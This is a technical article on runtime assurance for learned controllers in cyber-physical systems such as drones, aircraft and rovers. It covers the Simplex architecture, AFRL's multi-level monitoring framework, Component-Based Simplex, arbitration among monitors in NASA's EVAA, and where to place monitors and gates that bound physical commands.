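# Runtime assurance for machine-learning components in cyber-physical systems: where to place the monitors that gate physical commands

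## What runtime assurance is and why learned components need it

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while a component that nobody can fully verify controls it. A simpler, trusted mechanism checks the machine's state and the component's commands, and overrides those commands when they would lead to harm. The method applies to cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as aircraft, cars, spacecraft, factory plant and medical pumps. Control engineers developed the basic method in the 1990s for ordinary software. Engineers now also use it for neural networks, which can control such machines well but are hard to verify with the usual methods.

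A neural network can control a small delivery drone with four rotors. The drone's camera, satellite receiver and inertial sensor take measurements, which software combines into an estimate of the drone's state, meaning its position, speed, tilt and rate of turn. The controller is the software that turns this state and a goal, such as the next waypoint, into a command. Here the controller is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its command consists of four numbers, one thrust value per rotor. The motor electronics convert each number into a current, which the motors, the drone's actuators, convert into motion. The drone tilts, the sensors take new measurements, and the loop repeats many times a second.

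Software can observe the plant (the thing under control) only through a sensor and influence it only through an actuator, as Crenshaw (2008) stresses in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*. A bad command therefore does no harm until it reaches an actuator. The last point at which anything can stop or change it is the actuation boundary, which on the drone lies just ahead of the motors. Runtime assurance puts a gate there or further upstream, and the network's commands take effect only if they get through it.

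### Why testing before deployment does not suffice

Commercial aviation has the best-known safety target for machines of this kind. Regulators demand evidence of safety against every failure more likely than "extremely improbable". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, puts that threshold at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. NASA's experimental SIFT flight computer had the same target for each hour of a ten-hour flight, according to the University of Pisa's *A case study*.

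The test time that this figure implies follows from the exponential reliability function, the most common one according to the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate per hour and R(t) is the probability of no failure in t hours. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent, of running for three billion hours without a failure. So testers who want 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ need about three billion hours of flight without a failure. One drone flying continuously would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of a thousand would take about 342 years.

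A small drone does not have to meet the airliner's figure. In Europe's "specific" category for unmanned aircraft, the requirements scale with the mission, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the standard for runtime assurance that the standards body ASTM first published in 2017. With a target of one failure in a million hours, three million failure-free hours would be enough, and the fleet of a thousand could collect them in about four months. But those hours are evidence only about the network that flew them, in the conditions it flew in. Retraining produces a different controller, and the inputs change in winter light or a new city.

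Flight hours alone cannot practically demonstrate that conventional flight software is safe either, so its certification rests largely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed it. Much of that evidence is missing for a learned controller. Testers cannot work through every case instead, because adaptive software can have a near-infinite number of states, which leads Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) to call exhaustive offline testing impossible in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*. They propose to shift the burden of proof onto a mechanism that bounds the software's behaviour while it runs and is itself easier to prove. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, starts from the same problem: mistakes in such software have immediate physical consequences, and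 formally verifying all of it is often impractical.

### The Simplex architecture

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University first developed the arrangement that most later work builds on so that engineers could safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while these were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, illustrate the need for it with an anecdote from industry. A research department had found a better way to run a production process and had shown it on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The standard defence against computer failure, in which several copies of a program vote on each output, does not solve this problem.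 If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Their solution was to drop the requirement that redundant programs agree. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. One controller can then be old, simple and trustworthy while the other is new and better. To demonstrate this, the three built a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software as it ran, even if they introduced bugs. By their account, the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a standard process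 in semiconductor manufacturing.

In 2001 Lui Sha gave the principle the name still used for it, "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a seminar summary of Sha's article, reliability depends more on whether a simple and reliable core secures the critical functions than on how diverse the redundant programs are. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified the slow Bubble Sort but cannot verify a much faster program. They let the faster program sort the list through an interface that only allows it to move items, not add, delete or alter them. A quick single-pass check then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The output is therefore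 always correct, whatever the fast program does, and the time it takes has a known limit.

Control is harder to check, because engineers often can't tell whether a thrust command is correct the way they can tell whether a list is sorted. They can, however, check where the command would take the machine. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without proof that they are correct.

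On the drone, Simplex would use the neural network as the high-performance controller and run a simple, verified controller beside it that can do little more than level the drone, bring it to a hover and land it. Both controllers read the state and compute a command in every cycle. Decision logic predicts the state that the network's command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover the drone from that state, a switch sends the network's command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the simple controller's command.

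The guarantee for the whole drone depends on three of these four parts. The simple controller must keep the drone within its limits from every state in which it may have to take over. The decision logic must recognise in time that a command would put the drone in a state the simple controller can't safely handle, which requires accurate information about the drone's state. The switch must deliver the command that the logic selected, and no other command may reach the motors. Sha adds that the underlying platform must prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the trusted parts, run those parts on time, and keep the simple controller working under every fault that the designers have assumed. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, certification requires the trusted parts to meet the assurance level that the complex component's function demands, so if that function is safety-critical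 at aviation's highest level, the trusted parts must meet that level too.

The network itself needs no proof of correctness because the safety argument does not depend on how it computes its commands. For the same reason, a human pilot can take the network's place, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. Some designs leave the fallback unproven as well. In these, Hobbs and colleagues explain, the monitor simulates each escape path that the fallback proposes and accepts it only if it ends somewhere safe; when no new path passes, the machine follows the last one that did.

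The quality of the network still matters. Hobbs and colleagues want runtime assurance to add to some existing confidence in the complex controller, not replace it, and a drone whose network keeps triggering the fallback will deliver few parcels. The proof also holds only for the machine the engineers modelled. Simplex handles software failures well, but a physical failure such as a damaged rotor changes how the machine responds, so the original design may no longer work, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex*.

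Airliners used a version of this arrangement before learned controllers were an issue. Sha describes the Boeing 777 as having a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

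### Why a state that breaks no rule may already be lost

The decision logic has to check whether the machine can still avoid breaking a rule, as well as whether it is breaking one now. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The car has not broken the rule yet, but it will in about 14 milliseconds. Even if it brakes at one g, roughly the best that ordinary tyres allow, it needs more than 300 feet to stop.

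The constraint set contains all states that break no safety rule at this moment, and the car is in it. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the system can stay there for all future time, and the car left it some 300 feet ago. At three miles per hour, the same car in the same spot could stop within four inches, so whether a state is in the safe set depends on speed as well as position. Sha and colleagues had already distinguished operational, hazardous and mishap states in 1995, but their illustration of a safety margin, the distance to the edge of a cliff, leaves out the speed of approach.

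A monitor that intervenes only after a rule is broken is too late. It has to act while the state is still in the safe set, whose boundary depends on what the fallback can do. Worn brakes, for example, make the set smaller. The fallback also needs a condition in which it can remain indefinitely. A car or a rotor drone can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and may have to fly a safe circle. Designers want the safe set to be as large as possible because the network can operate only inside it.

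### Neighbouring methods

Runtime verification supplies one part of runtime assurance, the monitor. The monitor is derived from a formal specification and checks whether events from the running program comply with it. It may trigger a correction or only report the result, and some monitors only analyze logs after the run has ended. A runtime verifier on the drone, for example, could record that the drone had entered a forbidden zone. Runtime assurance also requires a gate with authority over the command and a fallback that can take over.

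Another approach is to verify the network itself, which means trying to prove before deployment that its outputs are safe. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable work on provably safe neural controllers, but judge that the complexity and changing nature of such systems often rule out a rigorous guarantee. Such a proof covers only one network and tends to get harder as networks grow, while the proof behind a gate stays the same size. However, a gate works only where engineers can build a fallback they trust. The two methods can be combined. Nagarajan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on autopilots, note that a developer may claim partial credit for whatever assurance the complex component already has.

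### Names for the parts

Researchers in control theory, computer science and aviation named the parts of a runtime assurance system independently. In the ASTM standard, a complex function is any function, learned or not, that falls short of the required assurance and that the other parts must bound.

| Part | ASTM standard, in Nagarajan and colleagues | Simplex, in University of Illinois slides | Clark and colleagues | Hobbs and colleagues |
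|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | complex function | complex high-performance subsystem | advanced controller | primary controller |
| Monitor | safety monitor | safety check | monitor | boundary monitor, safety monitor, watchdog |
| Gate | RTA switch | fallback switch logic | switching mechanism | decision logic |
| Recovery function | recovery function | simple high-assurance (fallback) subsystem | reversionary controller, safety controller | backup controller, safety controller |

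Some designs combine functions from different rows. Clark and colleagues let the monitor perform the switch, and the trusted "safety unit" in the 1995 design included both the fallback and control over incoming and outgoing messages.

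## How the Air Force Research Laboratory extended Simplex beyond controllers

Simplex protects a machine against a bad controller, but a drone with a perfect controller can still crash if its route-planning software sends it into a hillside. Several layers of software sit above the controller on an autonomous aircraft, and developers want learned or adaptive components in all of them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) funded much of the work that extended runtime assurance to those layers.

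### From flight control to a research programme

Barron Associates, a small research company in Charlottesville, Virginia, and the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the original concept of "run time assurance" around 2002. According to a 2013 study for AFRL by Clark and colleagues, the two firms wanted a way to put advanced, complex flight control functions into service, and their concept resembled Simplex. An Air Force initiative began in 2004, according to *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a talk by Schierman, the engineer who has led Barron's work on the subject since 2004.

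Barron's framework added a transition controller, which manages the handover to the recovery function. Wong, Schierman and colleagues explain in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* that an abrupt handover can upset the machine or demand more movement than its actuators can deliver. Barron had already applied the framework to an automatic landing system under an Air Force contract. Wong and colleagues tried it in simulation on a jet engine whose advanced controller regulated an estimate of thrust, which no sensor on the engine measures. The monitor was to switch to a conventional controller if, for example, the fan reached 4,200 revolutions per minute, or if any of six measured values differed from the estimator's value by more than 1 percent. The second check can catch a bad estimate while the engine is still within its physical limits.

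These designs protected one loop at a time. Barron did protect both a flight controller and a guidance system, but *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) points out that the two mechanisms worked independently.

In their 2013 study, Clark and colleagues list five problems in flight certification that developers can solve only at run time: unanticipated interactions between vehicles, other unanticipated external interactions, untested system modes, autonomous decision-making, and mission decisions with flight-critical consequences. A monitor that checks only the control surfaces would miss the cause of most of these problems.

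AFRL put four questions to researchers in control theory and computer science. One was which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds that account for every known failure mode and still leave an adaptive component enough room to adapt. Another was how to run those algorithms on board when many of the bounds are hard to compute even offline. Clark and colleagues also wanted a general switching mechanism that engineers could verify once and reuse on many systems, and that could detect when a switch was complete.

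Timing was a question because a monitor adds work to computers that already run to strict deadlines. Aircraft often have three redundant flight computers that must stay synchronized, and a monitor in its own protected partition needs extra messages, which add load to the data bus. The remaining question was whether model-based design and simulation could speed up development. That requires models that connect the monitoring software to the environment in which the vehicle moves. Clark and colleagues wrote that developers of autonomous vehicles had no common framework to implement at the time.

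### Four levels, each with its own monitor

Schierman, DeVore and colleagues proposed a runtime assurance framework in *Runtime Assurance Framework Development for Highly Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Barron's December 2015 final report to AFRL. Nagarajan and colleagues call it the seminal work on the subject and, to their knowledge, the first to raise the technical challenges of runtime assurance at several levels. It covers inner-loop control, outer-loop guidance, flight management for one aircraft and mission planning for a fleet. It also sets out a safety case for certification. Nagarajan and colleagues consider its approach especially important for existing aircraft that need a retrofitted mechanism before they can carry a new complex function.

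For example, a fleet of three small fixed-wing aircraft may have to photograph three towns. Mission planning assigns each aircraft a town. Flight management turns each assignment into a route. Guidance turns the route into target bank angles, speeds and climb rates, and inner-loop control turns those targets into movements of the control surfaces and the throttle. Schierman assumes that uncertifiable components may exist at every level, so every level needs monitoring. The right checks and recovery functions depend on the aircraft, but this fleet could use the following.

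An adaptive inner-loop controller outputs deflections of the ailerons, elevator and rudder many times a second. It malfunctions when the aircraft stops following its targets. In Schierman's example of a check at this level, the monitor limits the norm of the tracking error. A norm combines several errors into one number. For example, taking the square root of the sum of squares turns errors of 6 degrees in bank and 8 degrees in pitch into a norm of 10 degrees. If the norm exceeds its limit, a simpler certified control law takes over.

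Guidance can fail even when the inner loop follows it perfectly. It may command a bank so steep that the aircraft stalls, or let the aircraft drift out of the corridor around its route. The monitor therefore checks that the commands are within what the inner loop can handle and that the aircraft is inside the corridor. A suitable recovery function levels the wings and climbs, or circles at constant height over ground known to be clear.

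Flight management outputs a list of waypoints with heights and speeds. The list is faulty if a leg crosses a no-fly zone or passes too close to terrain, or if the whole route takes more fuel than the aircraft carries. The aircraft's motion may not reveal such a fault until it is too late, so the monitor has to check the route before guidance starts following it. If a route fails the check, the aircraft can stay on the last one that passed, if that still leads somewhere safe, or fly home along a route that engineers checked before take-off.

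The mission planner outputs assignments, which the aircraft in the fleets Schierman describes negotiate among themselves by radio. A plan is bad if it sends two aircraft through the same airspace at the same time, or sends one to a town from which it cannot return. Many such errors might be only a nuisance on a crewed mission, but Schierman argues that without human oversight even mission-critical systems have safety implications. The recovery function could be a default assignment that all three aircraft loaded before take-off. If only one aircraft reverts to it, two may arrive over the same town, so the fleet needs a protocol for switching together. *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (De Niz, 2017) describes work at Carnegie Mellon University on the related problem of specifying, verifying and combining several simple enforcers when vehicles coordinate on a mission.

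The 2015 report also considers several recovery functions within one runtime assurance system, where Simplex has a single one. More recovery functions can enlarge the safe set, as an air-traffic example in the 2013 study shows. Two aircraft must stay more than 5 miles apart. If x and y give the position of one relative to the other in miles, the forbidden region is

x² + y² ≤ 25

One aircraft holds its course and speed. The other can hold its course, turn left by a fixed angle, or turn right by the same angle. For each of these manoeuvres, engineers can compute the set of relative positions that lead to a conflict. Because the second aircraft can choose any of the three, a conflict is unavoidable only from positions that belong to all three sets.

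The monitor must decide when to intervene and also pick a recovery function that works from the current state, since a right turn may cause a collision that a left turn would avoid. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor should account for whether each recovery function is available and intact. The system may also move from one recovery function to another, so that it loses its capabilities gradually.

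Three of the report's authors later wrote a journal paper with Matthew Clark, who had introduced the 2013 study. *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems* (Clark, Richards and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework meant to protect feedback systems with advanced or experimental elements in an unmanned aerospace application.

### When one level switches and another does not

Each level depends on the ones below it. Flight management can plan a turn only if guidance and control can fly it. Engineers write down such dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts, which list a component's inputs and outputs, what the component assumes about the inputs, and what it guarantees about the outputs if the assumption holds. In Schierman's framework, the monitors check whether these contracts hold.

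The radius of a level turn shows how one contract leads to the next. It depends on the speed v, the bank angle φ and the acceleration of gravity g:

r = v² / (g tan φ)

Suppose the adaptive inner-loop controller guarantees to hold any bank angle up to 30 degrees that guidance commands. At 30 metres per second, the tightest turn then has a radius of 159 metres. Flight management relies on this guarantee when it plans a 90-degree turn with a radius of 200 metres.

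Now the inner-loop monitor detects a fault and switches to a recovery function that engineers have certified only up to 15 degrees of bank. The aircraft's tightest turn then has a radius of 342 metres. If the flight plan stays the same, the aircraft begins the corner at the planned point and comes out 142 metres wide of the route, perhaps over a boundary or into a slope. The recovery function has worked as certified, and the route was valid when the planner produced it. The guidance monitor may detect that the aircraft is leaving its corridor, but its recovery function may also depend on a 30-degree bank.

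Engineers could avoid this by planning every route for the weaker guarantee. The inner loop could then switch without affecting the levels above, but the tightest turn in normal flight would be more than twice as wide. Alternatively, the inner-loop monitor could send its decision to flight management, which would switch at the same time to a planner that uses only wide turns. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. An aircraft in a narrow valley may still have no room for a 342-metre turn when a fault occurs, so the flight-management monitor has to keep it out of such places while everything is working.

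According to Phan and colleagues, the 2015 report shows how runtime assurance can make several components of an unmanned aircraft's flight control system satisfy their contracts. The report discusses the possible need for coordinated switching but does not use it in its case study. It relies on Goal Structuring Notation for the safety of the whole system. This notation diagrams the claims and evidence in a safety argument and is less formal than a proof. Scott Stoller and Scott Smolka, two of the academics who co-wrote the report, worked with Schierman, Clark and others on a more formal version of the approach, the Component-Based Simplex Architecture.

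### Component-Based Simplex

Phan and colleagues reject two simpler designs. The first puts a single Simplex mechanism around the entire control system, which becomes hard to design and verify because engineers must analyse the whole system at once. The second uses a global monitor that can choose between the advanced and the recovery controller in each of n components. This gives 2ⁿ combinations, or 16 for one aircraft with four levels and 4,096 for three such aircraft.

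The other is an independent Simplex mechanism around each component. Nagarajan and colleagues describe runtime assurance as composable in roughly this sense, since engineers can protect each part of a function independently and also protect the whole function. But protecting each part independently cannot by itself ensure a property that depends on several parts. For example, a planner that sends a vehicle back to recharge relies on navigation to get it there before the battery runs out.

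Component-Based Simplex gives each component a contract and its own monitor, and uses a proof rule to combine the contracts. In its simplest form, leaving out the components' update periods, the rule reads:

⟨p⟩ M₁ ⟨q⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨p⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨q⟩

If component M₁ guarantees property q whenever p holds, and M₂ guarantees p without any assumption, then the two components running together guarantee q. Engineers can therefore derive M₁'s switching condition from M₂'s contract without knowing how M₂ works.

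The case study is a small ground rover that must visit a list of targets without running out of power or hitting an obstacle. It has no map and learns where a power station is only when it passes within 10 centimetres of one. Mission planning picks the next target, navigation steers, and the inner loop drives the wheels. When the battery runs low, mission planning switches to a recovery function that sets the last power station as the target.

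Without a map, the only route back known to be safe is the one the rover came by. Phan and colleagues considered three ways to retrace it. The rover could replay its old wheel commands in reverse, but small errors would accumulate. It could turn towards each recorded position and drive straight there, but this is slower, takes more energy and cuts across curves, where there may be obstacles. They chose the third way, which is to calculate the speed and turn rate that bring the rover closest to each recorded position, so that errors stay small.

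Mission planning must switch before the return trip becomes unaffordable. Its monitor triggers when

B ≤ E_MP + E_180 + BE_MP + (1 + ε) FE

B is the battery level and FE is the energy the rover has used since it left the station. E_MP is the most it could use before the next planning decision. BE_MP covers the drive back to its present position from wherever the rover is by then, and E_180 covers turning around. The factor ε allows for the return trip using more energy than the outward one.

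The safety proof is by induction. If the condition is false, the battery holds more energy than the sum on the right. The rover uses at most E_MP before the next decision, so it will still have more than enough energy to turn round, drive back to its present position and retrace the path from there to the station. So if the rover can return to the station at one decision, it can also return at the next.

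The last term in the sum, (1 + ε) FE, comes from navigation's contract. Only navigation's backtracking controller guarantees anything about energy, not its normal controller, so the designers wired the switching signal from mission planning directly to navigation to make both switch together. The advanced side of navigation contains another Simplex mechanism, which stops the rover before it hits an obstacle. This keeps the outward path free of collisions, so the return along the same path is also collision-free as long as the obstacles do not move.

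In a simulation with a full battery of 100 units, the rover reached its first target. On the way to the second, its battery fell to 29.07 units and it turned back. It reached the station with 0.07 units left, recharged, and went on to the second target by a different path. Phan and colleagues take the small remainder as a sign that the switching condition is tight, meaning that the rover does not turn back much earlier than it must. But they had set ε to zero and assumed perfect actuators and position estimates, and a return trip that took a quarter of a percent more energy would have stranded the rover. With real wheel slip and sensor errors, engineers would have to measure ε and make the rover turn back earlier. They would also have to drop the assumptions that the rover can stop instantly and that its software takes no time to run.

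### What carries over from control to planning

For a controller, engineers can base the safe set on an equation of motion. Hobbs and colleagues write this equation as ẋ = F(x, u), where x is the state, u is the command and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The safe set is invariant under a given control law, which means every trajectory that starts in the set stays there.

A mission plan has no such equation. It changes in jumps when a planner revises it, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Swapping two towns between two aircraft may make no difference, or it may leave one aircraft without the fuel to return. Bounds on a plan therefore take the form of rules and contracts. Schierman suggests linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true, such as "The aircraft is never in a no-fly zone."

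Phan and colleagues use a rule of this kind in a variant of the rover study, in which the rover has a map and must visit all its targets by a deadline. The planner may insert extra waypoints, and a poor choice of them could waste too much time. Before each decision, the monitor considers every position the rover could reach by the next decision and calculates an upper limit on the time the simple recovery controllers would need to visit the remaining targets from there. If any of these limits exceeds the time that would be left, planning and navigation both switch to the recovery controllers. The rule needs a deadline because a requirement to finish "eventually" cannot trigger a monitor, since the rover might always finish later. Phan and colleagues outline a proof for this variant but report no simulation of it.

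Both versions of the study keep parts of the control method. The monitor still checks, one decision ahead, whether the recovery function could handle the resulting situation. The proof still shows that if the situation is safe now, it will be safe at the next decision. The energy rule is a kind of invariant, although the proof uses no equation of motion and represents the physics through a few constants, such as the most energy the rover can use between decisions. Mission planning can thus treat navigation, wheel control and the rover itself as one "virtual plant" whose behaviour the contracts describe. If one of the constants is wrong, the proof at the planning level no longer holds.

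Joining the levels is harder, because a contract at the bottom may be a norm bound while one at the top may be a logical formula. Schierman identifies this difference in "languages" as a key problem. Engineers can reduce a numerical bound to a true-or-false statement, such as "the tracking error is below 10 degrees", and use it in the rules above. The planner then cannot distinguish an error of 2 degrees from one of 9.9 degrees.

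Engineers also cannot, in general, compute an exact safe set for the whole stack. The stack is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that even for a simple class of hybrid systems, whose continuous variables change at only two constant rates, no algorithm can always determine whether the system can reach a given region. Engineers can restrict the models or use cautious approximations, in which a proof of safety for a simplified model also holds for the original.

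### When monitors disagree

When a system has several monitors, two may select different manoeuvres at once. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the usual simple diagram of runtime assurance hides complicated configurations with multiple monitors and alternative functions, sometimes in hierarchies. Nagarajan and colleagues described a draft of the revised standard, which ASTM (2021) has since published. The draft required the monitor to give the gate one unambiguous selection and the designer to define a clear order of priority, but it did not prescribe how.

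The drafters put arbitration in the monitor but acknowledged that other designers might put it in the gate. Keeping it in the monitor leaves the gate as a simple switch that is easy to verify. Moving it to the gate lets engineers add or remove monitors more freely, but adds logic to the one component through which every command must pass. Nagarajan and colleagues say that arbitration among several monitors and recovery functions needs more research.

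NASA developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It grew out of an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. NASA wanted deterministic systems with higher authority to protect against catastrophic piloting faults, so that machine-learning components could have a lower level of certification.

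EVAA has separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, prefer several simple monitors to one large one because they are more robust and easier to verify. But using several monitors requires a gate with more than two positions and a rule for choosing among them. Each monitor reports the type of manoeuvre it requests and the consequence the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the highest consequence, and a coupler translates it into commands for the autopilot.

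Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* gives examples of the ranking for an unmanned aircraft. Poor separation from other traffic counts as a behavioural matter, hitting the ground as a loss of property, and a collision in the air as a loss of life. The rules of behaviour determine when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the vehicle. In Hook and Skoog's diagram, a monitor's request contains a manoeuvre and a consequence but no probability, although Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety". Likelihood matters mainly earlier, when each monitor decides whether to make a request. A monitor that triggers too readily for a grave hazard would therefore override well-founded requests about lesser ones.

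In flight tests that began in May 2017, Skoog's team tested conflicts between waypoint following, a geofence and ground collision avoidance near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. A similar example shows how far the ranking can resolve such conflicts. A small unmanned aircraft flies north up a valley at 30 metres per second, 100 metres above the floor. A geofence crosses the valley 200 metres ahead, and a no-fly zone to the west rules out a left turn. The geofence monitor requests a right turn onto an easterly heading. At 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft completes the turn about 40 metres short of the fence, above the foot of a hillside that rises one metre for every four metres of horizontal distance. If it then flies level, it will hit the slope 400 metres further on, about 13 seconds later.

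The ground-collision monitor calculates that a turn to either side would clear the hill. It has no information about the fence and requests a left turn, which would take the aircraft north across the fence. If the gate always carried out the latest request, the aircraft might swing back and forth between the two hazards as the monitors triggered alternately.

Ranking by consequence stops this. If the fence only marks the edge of the area where the operator may fly, crossing it is a behavioural matter, while hitting the hill is a loss of property, so the ground-collision monitor takes priority and the aircraft crosses the fence. If a crowd has gathered beyond the fence, the geofence monitor takes priority because crossing could cost lives, and the aircraft holds its easterly heading into the hill. This puts human life before the vehicle, but the designers must have given the monitor information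 about the crowd. Ranking by class alone also can't resolve a conflict in which both requests concern loss of life.

In this valley the aircraft could avoid both the ground and the fence by turning right again, to the south. It would clear the slope by about 60 metres and fly back down the valley. Neither monitor requested that manoeuvre, so a rule that only chooses between their requests cannot select it. Skoog's design for EVAA's second phase also gives the selection rule information about non-viable manoeuvres, sorted by consequence. The geofence monitor could then exclude the left turn and the ground-collision monitor the straight path, which would leave the right turn. Each monitor would have to evaluate manoeuvres proposed by other monitors as well as its own, which takes more computation and makes the monitors more complex and less independent.

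## Deciding where to put the monitor and the gate

Engineers can put monitors and gates at any level of an autonomous machine, from the mission plan down to the motors. They first have to establish that a gate can protect the machine. This requires a safe condition that the machine can reach from wherever the gate intervenes, and a monitor that detects danger while the machine can still reach that condition.

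### When a gate cannot help

Finding a safe condition takes knowledge of the particular machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft manoeuvring near another one. It cannot stop, because both are in orbit, but it can wait near the target without firing its thrusters. It can either follow the target's orbit some distance ahead or behind, or coast around the target on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If it has to stay at least 100 metres away, the smallest such ellipse passes 100 metres above and below the target and 200 metres ahead of and behind it. Even a tiny disturbance can push the spacecraft off these paths, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend a control law that steers it back, or a wider safe region around the path.

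Some machines may have no safe state to fall back on. Stopping an infusion pump does little harm if it is delivering a mild painkiller, but it can kill a patient if the pump is delivering a drug that maintains their blood pressure. The fallback would have to be a steady dose, and if doctors cannot name a dose that is safe for every patient, the gate has nothing to switch to. Some actions also cannot be undone. Once a drone has dropped a parcel over a busy street, no recovery function can bring it back, so a gate helps only if it checks the release command before the latch opens.

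A gate also fails if no trusted measurement changes before the harm occurs. For example, if a drone flies towards a thin wire that none of its sensors can detect, the monitor will not intervene.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the published revision of the runtime assurance standard, requires the designer to identify the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The standard calls these shared conditions the system's coverage and forbids using the system outside them.

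Even where a gate would work, it may not be worthwhile. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance can add cost and complexity, require more evidence for certification, and give attackers more targets. It also adds hardware and software that can fail. They advise against using it when a simple controller can do the job, ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. For a system critical to neither safety nor the mission, it may be a needless complication. The ASTM standard says designers should not use it to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

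That leaves systems where a failure matters, where only a complex or learned component can do the work, and where nobody can certify that component by the usual means.

### Observing and intervening

Where the monitor observes and where the gate intervenes are separate choices. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) propose a monitor for light aircraft that reads an uncertified autopilot's sensor inputs and control commands but alters neither. If these signals show that the aircraft is heading for an unsafe or unrecoverable state, the monitor disables the autopilot and returns control to the pilot.

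The ASTM standard allows the monitor to observe the complex function's output, the gate's output, the behaviour of the "larger system", or any combination of these. The larger system is the one that contains the runtime assurance system, and it may be a whole aircraft or part of one, such as an engine.

A drone approaching a fence shows how much depends on what the monitor observes. The drone flies at v = 15 metres per second, the fence is 60 metres ahead, and the planner has just set a waypoint beyond it. If the drone can brake at a = 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

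v² / 2a = 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

It can fly another 22.5 metres before it has to brake, so the last moment to act is 1.5 seconds away.

A check on the plan compares the waypoint with the fence and rejects the waypoint immediately. A check on motion commands that also uses the drone's position and speed triggers within the 1.5 seconds, when the distance to the fence is almost down to the stopping distance. A range check on motor speeds never triggers because steady flight at 15 metres per second needs only ordinary motor speeds, so the drone crosses the fence after four seconds.

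Hobbs and colleagues describe clamping, a common form of range check that also corrects the value. If a command u must lie between −1 and 1, the clamp outputs max(−1, min(1, u)). This guarantees that the actuator can carry out the command, but not that the command is safe.

The range check fails because its monitor doesn't use the drone's position and speed. If it did, a gate at the motors could stop the drone before the fence, as a gate on motion commands could. But the motor gate would have to replace four motor speeds instead of issuing one command to brake, so its fallback would have to be a complete flight controller.

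The plan check is weak in a different way, because it misses faults in the software that carries out the plan. If the waypoint is safely inside the fence but faulty guidance software steers the drone past the waypoint, the plan passes the check and the drone still crosses the fence. The check on motion commands fires in time, because it depends only on how the drone is moving and not on which component is at fault.

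### Four places for the gate

Nagarajan and colleagues write that engineers can apply runtime assurance to inputs, processing or outputs without much change to the basic design. Their examples include sensor-fusion software, a neural-network flight controller and an actuation system. A drone with separate software for perception, planning, guidance and motor control has four places for a gate. The motion command in the table is the target that guidance sends to the flight controller, such as a velocity.

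| | Perception output | Plan | Motion command | Final actuator command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Missed or false obstacles, wrong position | Unsafe routes and waypoints | Faults in planning and guidance | Faults in any software upstream |
| Context available | Raw data and other sensors | Map, fences, fuel, mission | Current state and immediate target | Command values, plus any state data sent to the monitor |
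| Time left before harm | Depends on how far the sensors reach | Often minutes | Usually seconds | Seconds at most, sometimes much less |
| Simplicity of the check | Hard, since the right answer is unknown | Fairly simple geometry and sums | Needs a simple model of motion | Trivial for ranges, hard for safety |
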